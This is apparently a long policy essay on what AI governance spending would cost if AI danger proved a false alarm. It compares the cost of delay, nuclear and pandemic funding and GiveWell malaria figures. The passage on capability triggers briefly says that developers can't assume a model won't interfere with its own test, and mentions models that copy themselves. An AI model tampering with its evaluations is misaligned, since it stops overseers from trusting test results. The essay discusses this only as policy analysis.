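In Brownstone Institute's *How a Techno-Optimist Became a Grave Skeptic*, the economist Roger Bate argues that a government acting to prevent a catastrophe gets less of the feedback that would correct its mistakes. He says officials can call a failure a necessity, make others bear the consequences and keep their reasons secret on grounds of security. The institute is known for opposing Covid restrictions, and Bate relies heavily on that example, but the overspending on the year 2000 bug showed that weak feedback is a real problem.

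Lind objects to making AI itself the subject of regulation. He says there is "no 'one' AI", only tools that people use in medicine, commerce, defence and other fields, and that the existing laws for those fields will do, with some changes. If he is right, a false alarm would leave a general AI regulator without the special danger it was meant to address, and other regulators would already cover most of its remaining work. The DNA committee ended up in a similar position when it reviewed the same gene therapy trials as the medicines regulator.

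Surveillance powers would be the most worrying to leave in place. Weiss-Blatt (2026), in *The Power Grab of the AI Doomers*, describes a June 2026 paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence. The paper lists 28 possible ways to detect violations of such a ban, including searches, lie detector tests, sting operations and monitoring of what people type into AI systems. These are options for enforcing a treaty that doesn't exist, and most of them have no close equivalent in the American state laws or the EU's AI Act. Her warning is still a good reason to judge a ban separately from an incident-reporting system.

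Such bodies don't always last, though. The DNA committee went on for decades, but the public bodies for the year 2000 bug closed within weeks or months. AI policy in the United States has so far been easier to abolish than to keep. A January 2025 executive order removed regulatory barriers to AI development, and when Congress wouldn't forbid states to regulate AI, President Trump tried to do it with another order that December, according to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*. For now, an American AI body is at least as likely to close too early as too late.

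Whether the complaint about small companies holds depends on which companies a law covers. *AI 2027*, an essay on the site From the New World about the scenario of the same name, cites an estimate that one reporting rule could take a business up to 1,140 hours. The rule appears to be the proposed Biden-era one that Winter and Bullock compared to about five companies sending an email every few months. Even 1,140 hours is a little over half of one person's working year, or about $340,000 at the $600,000 a year that an employee of a leading laboratory was estimated to cost.

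That is less than a thousandth of the revenue of a company with $500 million in sales, the threshold above which New York's law applies. A start-up with ten employees would lose more than 5% of its working time to the same paperwork. Rules with a high threshold therefore do little to protect large companies from small rivals, but they would start to if legislators lowered the threshold without cutting the paperwork.

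### What delay would cost

A rule can delay AI's benefits by making a company wait for a licence or test a model for longer before release. It can also discourage a company from building a product at all. Reporting duties delay almost nothing, because the company can release its model and file the report at the same time. A pause on development delays every benefit that depends on new models.

If AI would have been powerful and safe anyway, such delays gain nothing and could lead to many deaths. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose advanced AI eventually lets doctors prevent one in a hundred of those deaths. Reaching that point a month later would then mean about 50,000 more deaths. Nobody knows the right fraction, and delaying a model by a month might delay a medicine by less than that, since clinical trials take years anyway.

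The boldest estimate is in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a working paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026). He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, ageing. He counts only people alive today and assumes that a successful superintelligence would let them live for about 1,400 years, the average lifespan if people always kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old.

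A gain that large can make enormous risks look acceptable. Someone with 40 years left would, on average, gain from superintelligence even if it had a 90% chance of killing everyone, because a 10% chance of 1,400 years gives an average of 140 years.

Developers may still have reason to wait, because waiting might reduce the risk. In a simplified version of the trade-off, the loss from waiting a year is the roughly 0.7% of people who die in that year. With a 10% chance of catastrophe, the wait is worthwhile only if a year of safety research lowers that chance by at least about 0.7 percentage points. In a false alarm there is no risk to lower, so it would be best not to wait.

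Bostrom's full model adds discounting and quality of life, among other factors. According to *Nick Bostrom Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a summary on the forum LessWrong, a pause could be useful in a fairly wide range of scenarios but should probably be short. The summary adds that Bostrom draws no specific policy advice from the model because he considers it too simplified. Haggstrom points out in *Full speed ahead* that, under the model, launching immediately is sometimes the best choice even with a 95% chance of doom. He objects to the model's exclusive focus on people alive today.

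The cost of delay depends less on data about AI than on whether people who don't yet exist should count. Bostrom (2003) counted everyone who might live in the future, and concluded that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. People who expect AI to be a normal technology would also reject the 1,400-year lives, and would put the cost of delay far lower than Bostrom's newer paper does.

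Delay can also make a real danger worse. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a period of very fast AI progress in which researchers can use a pause to learn about safety. A month's pause at the start lowers the cumulative hazard, the total risk over the period, by 0.117, which would raise a 50% chance of survival to about 56%. Later pauses help less, and from about month 16 a month's pause does net harm. By then the current model is already dangerous, so a pause exposes people to it for longer, and there is little later risk left for new safety knowledge to reduce.

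If companies move computing power into safety research during the pause, the first month is worth more than twice what it otherwise would be, but pauses still stop being worthwhile before month 17. These figures come from one scenario, but the model's general result is that early delays are worth most. That is awkward for anyone who wants to wait for proof, because the evidence is weakest at the start.

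Some governance might reduce delay. Kapoor and Narayanan argue in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that governments that don't invest in resilience now may later feel forced to restrict who can have advanced AI, which would be more burdensome and less effective than resilience. A country that already has good testers and emergency plans is less likely to ban AI systems in a panic.

### How to limit the costs

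People can decide in advance how an institution will shrink if the danger looks less likely. Existing AI laws and grants contain some of the tools for doing this, though legislators and donors mostly designed them for other purposes.

A funder can release a budget in stages, committing a basic sum and paying the rest only if the institution meets a condition. Coefficient's grant to Resolution works like this, but its conditions concern hiring and computing needs, not whether the danger is real. A better condition for a testing institute might be that outside reviewers found its results had helped someone make a decision.

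Funding an institute in stages makes hiring harder. A good engineer may not leave a safe job for an institute that could lose its funding next spring. Staged funding also gives the institute a reason to find something frightening just before each funding decision, so someone else should judge whether it has met the condition for more money.

A sunset clause ends a power or a body on a fixed date unless legislators renew it. Under one in California's SB 53, the group assigned to plan a public computing cluster dissolves once it has delivered its report, but the law's reporting duties have no end date.

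Article 97 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission change certain parts of the law, including the computing threshold for the most advanced models. This power lasts for five years from August 2024 and is then renewed automatically for another five years unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. Under a true sunset clause, the power would end unless someone acted to renew it.

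Opponents of regulation can use time limits too. In 2025 some Republicans proposed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, which would also have cancelled existing state laws, according to American Affairs' *Beyond Safetyism* (2025). Ten years is a very long time in AI (ChatGPT did not exist in 2015), so a law with that time limit would barely be temporary.

Renewal can become a habit. Congress set some of the surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001 to expire in 2005, then kept extending them until 2020. A law can also lapse without anyone deciding that the danger was a false alarm. An American law that protected companies when they shared information about cyberattacks lapsed for about six weeks in the autumn of 2025 because Congress hadn't renewed it before a government shutdown. An incident-reporting system for AI could lapse in the same way.

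Scheduled reviews make someone look at the evidence without putting the institution's existence at stake. From January 2027, California's technology department must recommend each year whether to update SB 53's definitions of the models and developers it covers. Article 112 of the EU's AI Act requires the Commission to evaluate the AI Office by August 2028. The evaluation must cover whether the office has enough power and whether it needs to be upgraded and given more resources, but it doesn't have to cover whether the office should be smaller.

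The Commission will also be reviewing part of itself. The study of the 1976 vaccination programme was useful partly because outsiders wrote it and asked what officials should have decided differently. A review of an AI institution should also have outside authors, who should be required to say what they would cut.

A law can tie most of its requirements to what models can do, so that they apply only once somebody builds a model that needs them. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 operations, and California's law covers models above 10^26. These thresholds are based on the amount of computing, which is easy to count but only a rough guide to ability.

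Rules triggered by a model's abilities would tighten in steps. Every large developer would register and report incidents. If tests showed that a model could guide a beginner through making a dangerous virus, the developer would also have to bring in outside auditors and protect the model against theft. If the model could run for weeks and copy itself to other machines, the developer would also face stricter limits on releasing it. SB 53 does part of this. It requires large developers to explain in their safety frameworks how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but it lets them choose the thresholds.

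If AI stays weak, duties triggered by capability tests never take effect and impose little burden. If AI becomes powerful but safe, they take effect anyway, because the tests measure what a model can do, not whether it will cause a catastrophe. The law therefore needs a way to lift these duties. The EU has a limited one, which lets a company whose model the Commission has designated as a systemic risk ask it to reconsider the designation after six months.

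Triggers can also fail to go off. Companies have reasons to set the thresholds high, and after the Hugging Face break-in, developers can't assume that a model won't interfere with its own test. If early pauses are the most valuable, as in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a trigger that requires strong evidence may start a pause too late to do much good.

The people who set up an institution should write down what would convince them that it is too big. Richards and colleagues offer a starting point. They argue that an AI system would need humans until machines ran the whole supply chain, from mines to chip factories, and that people would see this coming. They call such developments checkpoints. If factories and mines still depended on human workers in 2040, that would be evidence against one route to extinction.

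A false alarm about one danger wouldn't count against the others. A terrorist could make a virus with AI's help even if mines were never automated. Ten years without a disaster would also prove little, since successful prevention would have the same result. More useful evidence would come from places where the protections are missing. If models that anyone can download and alter had been able to help with biological weapons for five years, and nobody had come close to using them that way, the danger from that ability would look much smaller. NIH relied on similar evidence when it loosened its DNA rules in steps and watched what happened.

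The people who write the list may still refuse to accept the evidence when it arrives, or may have picked tests that could never be passed. Asking sceptics to help write the list would reduce both problems.

The most serious mistake would be to close an institution just before it was needed. In 2018 the White House dissolved its pandemic directorate and moved the staff to other teams, less than two years before Covid-19. Former officials still disagree about how much that mattered. Rebuilding an AI institute could take years, because the staff would have found other jobs and AI companies would have stopped sharing their models.

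If the evidence of danger weakens, shrinking an AI governance institute is safer than closing it. Suppose the institute costs $80 million a year. Cutting it to a quarter of its size would save $600 million over ten years. Closing it would save another $200 million, but would lose the people who could still test a new model and expand the institute again. Any licences or compulsory delays should go first, because they do the most harm if the alarm is false, and incident reporting should go last.

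## What could the money do about pandemics, nuclear war and other catastrophes?

Cutting an $80 million AI institute to a quarter of its size would free $60 million a year. That is a lot of money in nuclear policy. In January 2026, a group of foundations funded $5.4 million of more than $68 million in promising proposals for reducing nuclear risk, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund*. In pandemic preparedness, where one stockpile can cost hundreds of billions, $60 million would add very little. The loss from a false alarm about AI therefore depends partly on which cause would otherwise have received the money.

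### What governments and donors pay now

Governments pay for nearly all work on nuclear risk. The US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) spends more than $2 billion a year on nonproliferation, which includes securing material that could be used in a bomb. In December 2025 it renewed a research grant worth $25 million over five years to a group of universities and laboratories led by Berkeley (NNSA, *NNSA renews university consortium grant for research and development*, 2025).

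Donors working on nuclear issues pay for think tanks, unofficial talks between rival powers, and training for new experts. The forecasting question *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues* lists their giving as $83.7 million in 2018, $49.8 million in 2019 and $27.2 million in 2021. Some of that drop may only reflect the timing of large grants.

The MacArthur Foundation, which by its own estimate had supplied about 45% of philanthropic funding for nuclear security, announced in 2021 that it was leaving the field. Its board no longer thought it realistic to end the production of weapons-usable nuclear material and eliminate the stocks by 2025. *Reclaiming Relevance* (Persbo and Seyle, 2025) says that a final $30 million from MacArthur would keep some organisations going for another year or so, so the money should now be running out. The number of foundations making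 grants in international security had already fallen from 75 in 1984 to 25 a decade later.

The main response has been a consortium that began in April 2025 with $10.2 million to spend over two years, according to Axios' *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks* (2025). That is about $5 million a year, whereas MacArthur's share of a typical year's giving would have been about $20 million. Some of the consortium's members were already funding nuclear work, so not all of its money is new. One of them, Carnegie Corporation of New York, is now the largest remaining donor and has given a little over $160 million to nuclear security in four decades.

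Donors give far more to AI safety than to reducing nuclear risk. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) estimates that climate philanthropy, at $9 billion to $15 billion in 2023, was about 20 times what donors gave to AI safety in 2024. That implies AI safety received $450 million to $750 million, at least 16 times the nuclear total for 2021. Coefficient uses the climate comparison to argue that AI safety is underfunded, and a nuclear think tank could use the gap with AI safety to argue the same about its own field.

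Pandemic preparedness is also mostly a public expense. The American agency that develops vaccines and drugs for health emergencies has a budget of about $1 billion a year. In 2022 the World Bank and the World Health Organization estimated that the world was more than $10 billion a year short of the international funding it needed to prepare for pandemics. Governments set up a Pandemic Fund that year, which awarded $885 million in its first two rounds. In August 2025 the US health department began winding down 22 vaccine projects, worth nearly $500 million, that used the mRNA technology behind the fastest Covid vaccines.

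Philanthropic spending on pandemic preparedness is harder to add up, because health foundations often fund it together with ordinary vaccine research. In 2022 the Gates Foundation and Wellcome each pledged $150 million over several years to the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which develops vaccines against epidemic diseases.

Asteroid detection depends almost entirely on governments. NASA requested about $277 million for planetary defence in fiscal 2025, most of it for NEO Surveyor, a space telescope that will look for dangerous asteroids. NASA has committed to building it for about $1.2 billion and launching it by June 2028. A charity, the B612 Foundation, planned a similar telescope for about $450 million but couldn't raise the money.

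### What the unfunded projects would cost

*What if the 1% gave 10%?* (Moorhouse, Harris and colleagues), published by the philanthropic adviser Longview, lists the costs of ambitious projects using 2023 figures. Its plan to prevent the next pandemic costs $297 billion. The table shows the main parts of that plan, along with a nuclear proposal.

| Project | Price | What it should achieve |
|---|---|---|
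| Testing wastewater at all 328 US ports of entry | $3 billion for ten years | Detect a new virus within weeks |
| Factories able to make 16 billion vaccine doses in three months | $15 billion | Vaccinate everyone who needs it within six months of a vaccine's discovery |
| Advanced respirators for essential workers | $10 billion for the US, $239 billion worldwide | Protect 40 million Americans, or about a billion people worldwide |
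| Germicidal light for every hospital bed and the 100 busiest airports | $40 billion | Kill 90% of airborne coronaviruses every eight minutes |
| An endowment for nuclear policy | $6 billion, once | Quadruple philanthropic funding permanently |

Respirators for the whole world account for four fifths of the pandemic plan's cost. The prices are rough, and several come from private conversations with people who work on these technologies. Covid cost the United States about $16 trillion, and Moorhouse and his co-authors say the plan would have repaid its cost more than 50 times if it had prevented the pandemic completely.

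The wastewater project looks good even on much more cautious assumptions. If there is a 10% chance in the next decade of another pandemic that costs the United States $16 trillion, the expected loss is $1.6 trillion, and a $3 billion monitoring system would pay for itself by reducing the damage by about 0.2%. The $3 billion equals two to eight years of the world's estimated spending on AI governance. The main doubt is whether anyone would act on the warning. Many governments had weeks of notice about Covid in January 2020 and did little.

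For the nuclear endowment, Moorhouse and colleagues start from philanthropic spending of less than $50 million in 2020. An endowment of $6 billion earning 3% a year after inflation would provide $180 million a year indefinitely. But they don't estimate how much the extra money would reduce the chance of a nuclear war, and it is hard to see how anyone could.

Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026) lists 12 projects, including $440,000 for crisis channels between nuclear rivals and $600,000 for a study of how to verify the treaty that bans nuclear weapons in space. A crisis channel might prevent a war or never carry an important message. Persbo and Seyle quote Mitchel Wallerstein, then a MacArthur vice president, as saying that many analysts thought private funding probably hadn't had a major effect on the end of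 the Cold War.

A donor who moves money from AI governance to nuclear policy is exchanging one benefit that nobody can measure for another. The nuclear danger is better established than the danger from AI, since the weapons exist and there have been several near misses. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles that weren't there, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reported a false alarm. But a particular grant still might not reduce the danger.

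### Why large catastrophes can't be judged one at a time

*Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows that when catastrophes are large, preventing every one that passes its own cost-benefit test can be a serious mistake, because preventing one changes the value of preventing another.

Their simplest example has two catastrophes, such as a plague and a war. Both are certain to happen later unless prevented, and each would halve what people have to live on. Preventing either one takes 35% of people's consumption, both now and later. Each is worth preventing on its own, because people would be willing to give up as much as 40% to do so. But the table shows that they should prevent only one.

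| What people prevent | Consumption now | Consumption later | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 100 | 25 | −5.00 |
| One | 65 | 32.5 | −4.62 |
| Both | 42 | 42 | −4.73 |

The welfare figure is 100 divided by consumption in each period, added across the two periods, with a minus sign in front, so a loss hurts more when people are already poor. Paying to prevent the war leaves people with less to live on now, so another sacrifice hurts more. They also expect to be richer later than if the war had happened, so they have less need for protection from the plague.

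Martin and Pindyck then build a fuller model, in which catastrophes strike at random and can happen more than once. For each one, *w* is the largest share of consumption people would give up for ever to prevent it, and *τ* is the share that prevention actually costs. A third number, *η*, measures how much more a lost dollar hurts as people get poorer. They convert benefits and costs into changes in welfare:

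- Benefit: *B* = (1 − *w*)^(1 − *η*) − 1
- Cost: *K* = (1 − *τ*)^(1 − *η*) − 1

The rule is to choose the set of projects with the highest score, which is 1 plus the sum of the benefits (the *B*s), all divided by the product of the (1 + *K*)s, where each *K* is a project's cost.

Suppose people would give up 60% of their consumption to prevent a war and 20% to prevent a plague, and that preventing the war would cost 20% of consumption and preventing the plague 10%. With *η* at 3, *B* is 5.25 for the war and 0.56 for the plague, and *K* is 0.56 for the war and 0.23 for the plague. Doing nothing scores 1, preventing only the plague 1.27, preventing both 3.53, and preventing only the war 4.00. People should therefore prevent only the war, even though preventing the plague would be worth twice its cost if considered alone.

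When there are only two catastrophes, the calculation is simpler. Once people have decided to prevent the war, the plague project is worth adding only if its *B* divided by its *K* is greater than 1 plus the war's *B*. Here the first figure is 2.4 and the second is 6.25, so the plague project is not worth adding.

If the war was never coming, people in the model are as well off as if someone had prevented it for free. Preventing the plague is then worth only about 4% of consumption, less than half what it costs. Most of the original 20% came from the risk that the plague would strike people whom the war had already made poor. If AI is like the war in this example, a false alarm lowers the value of the alternative too.

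But AI institutions work on a much smaller scale. In the model, reducing a catastrophe's yearly chance by 1% brings 1% of the *B* from preventing it entirely. Reducing the chance of the war by that much would raise the hurdle for the plague project only from 1 to about 1.05. A donor comparing an AI institute with a pandemic project can therefore use an ordinary cost-benefit test, unless the institute would remove a large part of an enormous risk.

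Martin and Pindyck also apply their rule to seven catastrophes, none of them AI, using numbers they call rough. With *η* at 2, society should prevent all of them except earthquakes and a climate catastrophe. With *η* at 4, it should prevent the climate catastrophe but not bioterrorism, storms or earthquakes. In both cases, it should act against a very deadly virus and nuclear terrorism. The model can't handle human extinction, because the loss of all consumption counts as infinitely bad whenever *η* is above 1.

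### Protection that works with or without AI

The rule also covers measures that reduce two dangers at once. The benefits add up, but people pay the cost only once. The table includes some pandemic protections of this kind.

| Measure | Natural pandemic | Deliberate attack without AI | Attack with AI's help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on AI models | No | No | Yes |
| Screening of DNA orders | No | Yes | Yes |
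| Wastewater monitoring | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Respirators and cleaner air | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Spare vaccine factories | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Companies that sell made-to-order DNA can screen orders by checking who the customer is and whether the order contains part of a dangerous virus. Screening is useful even if AI isn't dangerous, since researchers have already rebuilt horsepox, an extinct relative of smallpox, from DNA they ordered by mail. It does nothing about a virus that jumps from bats to people.

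*AI Could Break Things; Let's Use It As a Wakeup Call* argues that people who worry about AI-assisted bioterrorism should call for better ventilation instead of only arguing about what AI models may do. An AI-made virus would probably spread much as flu or Covid does, so cleaner air would protect against all three. As the essay says, this avoids much of the quarrel over regulating AI, but money spent on air filters still can't go to an AI institute.

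It is uncertain how much AI adds to the danger of a human-caused epidemic. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled general forecasters to estimate the chance that people would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

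Most of those surveyed didn't expect AI to do that until after 2030. The institute and the nonprofit SecureBio tested OpenAI's o3 model in April 2025 and found that it already could. By the experts' estimates, the risk had therefore risen fivefold, years earlier than they expected.

Later evidence pointed the other way. Active Site, a nonprofit, gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory to try three tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Of those who had AI models from mid-2025 as well as the internet, 5.2% completed all three, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet, a difference that could easily be chance. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reports that the median forecaster had expected 27% of the AI group to succeed. After learning the results, 65 of the 77 forecasters gave new estimates, and their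 median for the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

The trial shows that answering questions about experiments is easier than doing them. But those models are more than a year old, and newer ones are much more capable. The forecasters said that if AI made novices five times as likely to succeed in a repeat of the trial, they would raise their estimate to 0.7%.

In the first survey, the median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a living influenza virus. That estimate fell to 0.4% if developers kept the most advanced models private and hard to trick into helping, and the major economies also required DNA companies to screen customers and orders. The lower estimate assumes both AI safeguards and DNA screening, so the whole drop can't be attributed to screening.

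Even so, if the two measures cut the risk by 0.85 percentage points, they would prevent at least 850 expected deaths a year, because an epidemic in this survey kills at least 100,000 people. American regulators put the value of a statistical life, the sum a society will pay to prevent one expected death among its own members, at about $10 million. That makes the benefit at least $8.5 billion a year. It could be much higher, because many epidemics would kill far more than the minimum. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* models a rise in risk of the same size, from 0.15% to 1.0%, and puts the harm at 12,000 expected deaths a year, or about $100 billion.

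All of this depends on AI becoming very helpful to amateurs. If it never does, the safeguards on AI models lose most of their value, while DNA screening still protects against the 0.3% risk the experts saw to begin with. Monitoring, respirators and vaccine factories keep even more of their value, because natural pandemics will continue. By Moorhouse and colleagues' count, new pandemics have killed millions roughly every 20 years since 1918.

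Coefficient cites the fivefold increase in the survey as a reason to give more to AI safety. It is at least as good a reason to give to pandemic preparedness, and a donor who is unsure about AI risks less by giving there. The exception is a donor who mainly fears losing control of AI systems, since wastewater monitoring would help with that only if the AI released a virus.

### Which fields could spend more money soon?

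Nuclear policy could use tens of millions of dollars almost immediately. The Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers turned down more than $60 million of proposals that Longview considers promising. Longview raises money for this work, so it has a reason to praise the proposals, but the consortium funded only 12 of nearly 500 applications. Open Nuclear Network's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Invites Applications to Address Today’s Nuclear Risks* announced a second round, with grants of $50,000 to $1 million and a deadline in May 2026.

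Hundreds of millions of dollars would be much harder to spend well. Persbo and Seyle, whose organisation belongs to the consortium, admit that the field has attracted few new people or ideas. The first 12 grants averaged about $450,000, so if annual philanthropy quadrupled from $50 million to $200 million, funders would have to find and assess more than 300 extra grants of that size every year. An endowment could start smaller and pay for training first.

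Governments could also do more. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Reducing Nuclear Risks*, published in September 2026, sets out six ways for countries without nuclear weapons to reduce nuclear risks, chosen partly because government investment in them could soon have an effect.

Extra money would do the least for asteroid detection in the next few years, because NASA is already building the telescope the field needs most and a donor can't do much to bring the launch forward.

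Pandemic preparedness can absorb far more money than the other two, because much of it would buy equipment. Some of the money would have to wait, because the upgraded respirators in Longview's plan still have to be developed and germicidal lamps need more safety research before they go into every hospital. Governments would also have to help run the monitoring and maintain the vaccine factories, since donors can't do that alone. But filters and ordinary air-purifying respirators are already on sale, and the teams behind the cancelled vaccine projects could restart some of their work if they haven't broken up. Respirators cost about $120 each in Longview's figures, so $1.4 billion, the top estimate of a year's AI governance spending, would buy more than 11 million.

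## What could the money do for global health?

Money moved from AI governance to pandemic or nuclear policy would still pay for protection against a disaster that may never come. Global health spending, by contrast, addresses deaths that happen every year, some of which are cheap to prevent. The lives that the same money might have saved there are therefore the plainest measure of what would be lost if the danger from AI proved a false alarm.

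### Malaria and the fall in aid

Malaria killed about 610,000 people in 2024, slightly more than the year before, according to UN News (2025). About 95% of the deaths were in Africa, where three quarters of those who died were children under five, as Reid (2026) writes in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*. WHO's *New tools saved a million lives from malaria last year* (2025) estimates that wider use of vaccines, better nets and other new tools helped avert a million deaths in 2024.

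Much of that prevention depends on foreign aid, which is shrinking. Aid from the main donor countries fell by 23.1% in real terms in 2025, to $174.3 billion, the largest annual drop on record (OECD, 2026). Health aid fell by 21%, mostly because the United States cut its contribution by 67% (Think Global Health, 2025). Devpolicy's *New and important research findings about global health financing* (2025) puts health aid at $39.1 billion in 2025 and forecasts $36.2 billion for 2030. That would be more than 25% below the 2024 level (Coefficient Giving, 2026).

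Global health aid fell by about $10 billion between 2024 and 2025. Governments, donors and companies together spend between $370 million and $1.4 billion a year on AI governance, which would have replaced 4% to 14% of the lost aid.

*Impact of two decades of humanitarian and development assistance* (2026), a study in The Lancet Global Health, projects 9.4 million extra deaths by 2030 if aid of all kinds keeps falling at its current rate, and 22.6 million if donors make much deeper cuts. ISGlobal, the Barcelona institute that led the study, says the researchers based these projections on the past relationship between aid flows and death rates. Countries that received more aid may have differed in other ways, so these estimates are less certain than the result of a trial.

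### What it costs to save a life

GiveWell is an American nonprofit that looks for the programmes that save or improve the most lives per dollar. One of its favourites is the Against Malaria Foundation, which buys insecticide-treated bed nets. GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation* shows how GiveWell estimated the effect of spending $1 million on nets in Nigeria, as part of a grant it recommended in December 2024. The last column gives the range that GiveWell thinks has a 50% chance of containing the true value.

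| Step | Best guess | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of reaching one child under five | $20.20 | $15.15 to $25.25 |
| Children reached | 49,500 | – |
| Share who would have slept under a net anyway | 22% | 14% to 30% |
| Extra children under nets | 38,500 | – |
| Years of protection from a net | 1.2 | 0.8 to 1.5 |
| Malaria death rate among under-fives | 0.68% a year | 0.34% to 1.02% |
| Reduction in those deaths | 55% | 44% to 66% |
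| Deaths of under-fives averted | 170 | – |

Multiplying 38,500 children by 1.2 years, by 0.68% and by 55% gives a little over 170 deaths averted, at about $5,875 each. GiveWell then adds 53% to the estimated benefit for benefits and drawbacks that the simple model leaves out, and takes off 4% for risks specific to the charity. It takes off another 15% because other funders may move their own money elsewhere once GiveWell has paid. The final estimate is about $4,300 per life saved.

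The death rate is the most uncertain number in the table. At the low end of its range, the cost per life would double to about $8,600, and at the high end it would fall to about $2,900.

The cost of saving a life also varies between programmes. For grants made from 2022 to 2024, GiveWell (2021, updated November 2025) puts the average at about $3,500 for vitamin A supplements, $4,000 for preventive malaria medicine, $4,500 for small payments to parents who have their infants vaccinated, and $5,500 for mosquito nets.

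More recent figures are similar. GiveWell (2026) estimates that the $427 million it directed in its 2025 financial year will save 86,000 lives, or one for about every $5,000. That slightly overstates the cost, because the $427 million includes all grants, while the count of lives covers only grants aimed mainly at preventing deaths. In August 2026 GiveWell made its largest grant ever, $276 million for malaria nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. In *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC*, GiveWell expects the grant to avert about 67,000 deaths, at roughly $4,100 each.

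Five thousand dollars per life saved is therefore a fair round number, though GiveWell calls its own estimates "extremely rough" and advises readers not to take them literally. The forum post *Concerns about AMF from GiveWell reading part 3* uses GiveWell's 2021 model to argue that saving a life with nets could actually cost $20,000 or more. GiveWell's *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming* (2025) describes mistakes GiveWell found in its own work, including a failure in some cases to account for people who would have got the same help from another source.

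### How far would AI governance have to lower the risk?

At $5,000 a life, $1 billion saves about 200,000 people. Human extinction would kill all of the roughly 8.3 billion people alive today. To save 200,000 of them on average, $1 billion spent on AI governance has to lower the chance of extinction by about 0.0024 percentage points (200,000 divided by 8.3 billion).

That assumes the danger is real. If there is only a 10% chance that it is, nine tenths of the time the money lowers no risk at all, so it has to do ten times as much in the remaining tenth. The general rule is:

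Required cut = money spent ÷ (cost per life × number of people at risk × chance that the danger is real)

If there is a 10% chance that the danger is real, the institutions would have to cut the risk of extinction by 0.024 percentage points in the case where it is real. If extinction would be certain in that case without them, they would have to prevent it about once in 4,000 times. The required cut rises to 0.24 points if the chance is 1%, and to 2.4 points if it is one in a thousand.

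These numbers are small. If a donor accepts the median answer in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly bad, $1 billion has to remove only about one two-thousandth of that risk. But institutions need funding every year. If governance costs $1 billion a year for ten years, the whole programme has to lower the risk by 0.024 percentage points, or by 0.24 percentage points if there is a 10% chance that the danger is real.

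If the danger is a false alarm, AI governance prevents no catastrophe, and the loss from each $1 billion spent on it is the 200,000 lives the money could have saved, minus any other good the institutions do. At estimated current spending, the money could save between 74,000 and 280,000 lives a year. The $80 million a year spent on Britain's AI Security Institute could alone save 16,000. To be a no-regret measure by this comparison, the institute's work on fraud and abuse images would have to do as much good each year as saving those 16,000 people. Hardly any AI institution could pass that test, so for a donor who would otherwise buy mosquito nets, the case for AI governance depends almost entirely on the chance that the danger is real.

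### Other prices, ages and disasters

The table shows how the required cut changes with the assumptions. All figures are for $1 billion, and from the fifth row down they use a cost of $5,000 per life.

| Assumption | Cut needed if the danger is certainly real | Cut needed if there is a 10% chance that it is |
|---|---|---|
| $3,500 per life | 0.0034 points | 0.034 points |
| $5,000 per life | 0.0024 points | 0.024 points |
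| $10,000 per life | 0.0012 points | 0.012 points |
| $20,000 per life | 0.0006 points | 0.006 points |
| Counting years of life instead of lives | 0.0034 points | 0.034 points |
| Catastrophe kills 10% of people | 0.024 points | 0.24 points |
| Catastrophe kills 1% of people | 0.24 points | 2.4 points |
| Catastrophe kills a million people | 20 points | Impossible |

The cost per life matters less than one might expect, because moving from the cheapest programme to the critique's estimate of $20,000 per life changes the number of lives the money could save only sixfold.

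Age differences matter even less. Health programmes mainly save small children, who have more years ahead of them than the average person. If a child saved by a net lives another 60 years and the average person alive today has 43 years left, preventing extinction saves fewer years per person, and the required cut rises from 0.0024 to 0.0034 points. The 0.0034 figure is an upper estimate because nets also protect adults. GiveWell expected its December 2024 grant to avert about 27,000 deaths, including about 10,000 among people aged five or over.

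Some economists also give less weight to years further in the future. The forum post *Long-lasting insecticide treated nets* explains that at a discount of 3% a year, a child's 80 years of life count as only about 30. Discounting shrinks the advantage of saving the young, since it most reduces the years that a child would live and an older person wouldn't. With the same assumptions about ages, discounting brings the required cut back to about 0.0028 points.

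The size of the catastrophe matters far more than either. If an AI-assisted epidemic would kill a million people, $1 billion of governance would have to lower its probability by 20 percentage points to save as many lives on average as the nets. If it would kill 100,000, even certain prevention would save fewer people than the nets. A donor who thinks AI could cause terrible accidents but nothing close to extinction should usually prefer the health programmes, unless a governance measure is very cheap or very effective.

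However, one institution can reduce several dangers at once, and the benefits add up. If $1 billion lowered the chance of extinction by 0.001 percentage points and the chance of losing a tenth of humanity by 0.014 percentage points, together the two benefits would roughly equal the 200,000 lives, though neither would alone.

Counting deaths also omits the possibility that people permanently lose control of their future without anyone dying. For someone who fears that outcome, the table leaves out a reason to fund AI governance.

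### How well does anyone know these numbers?

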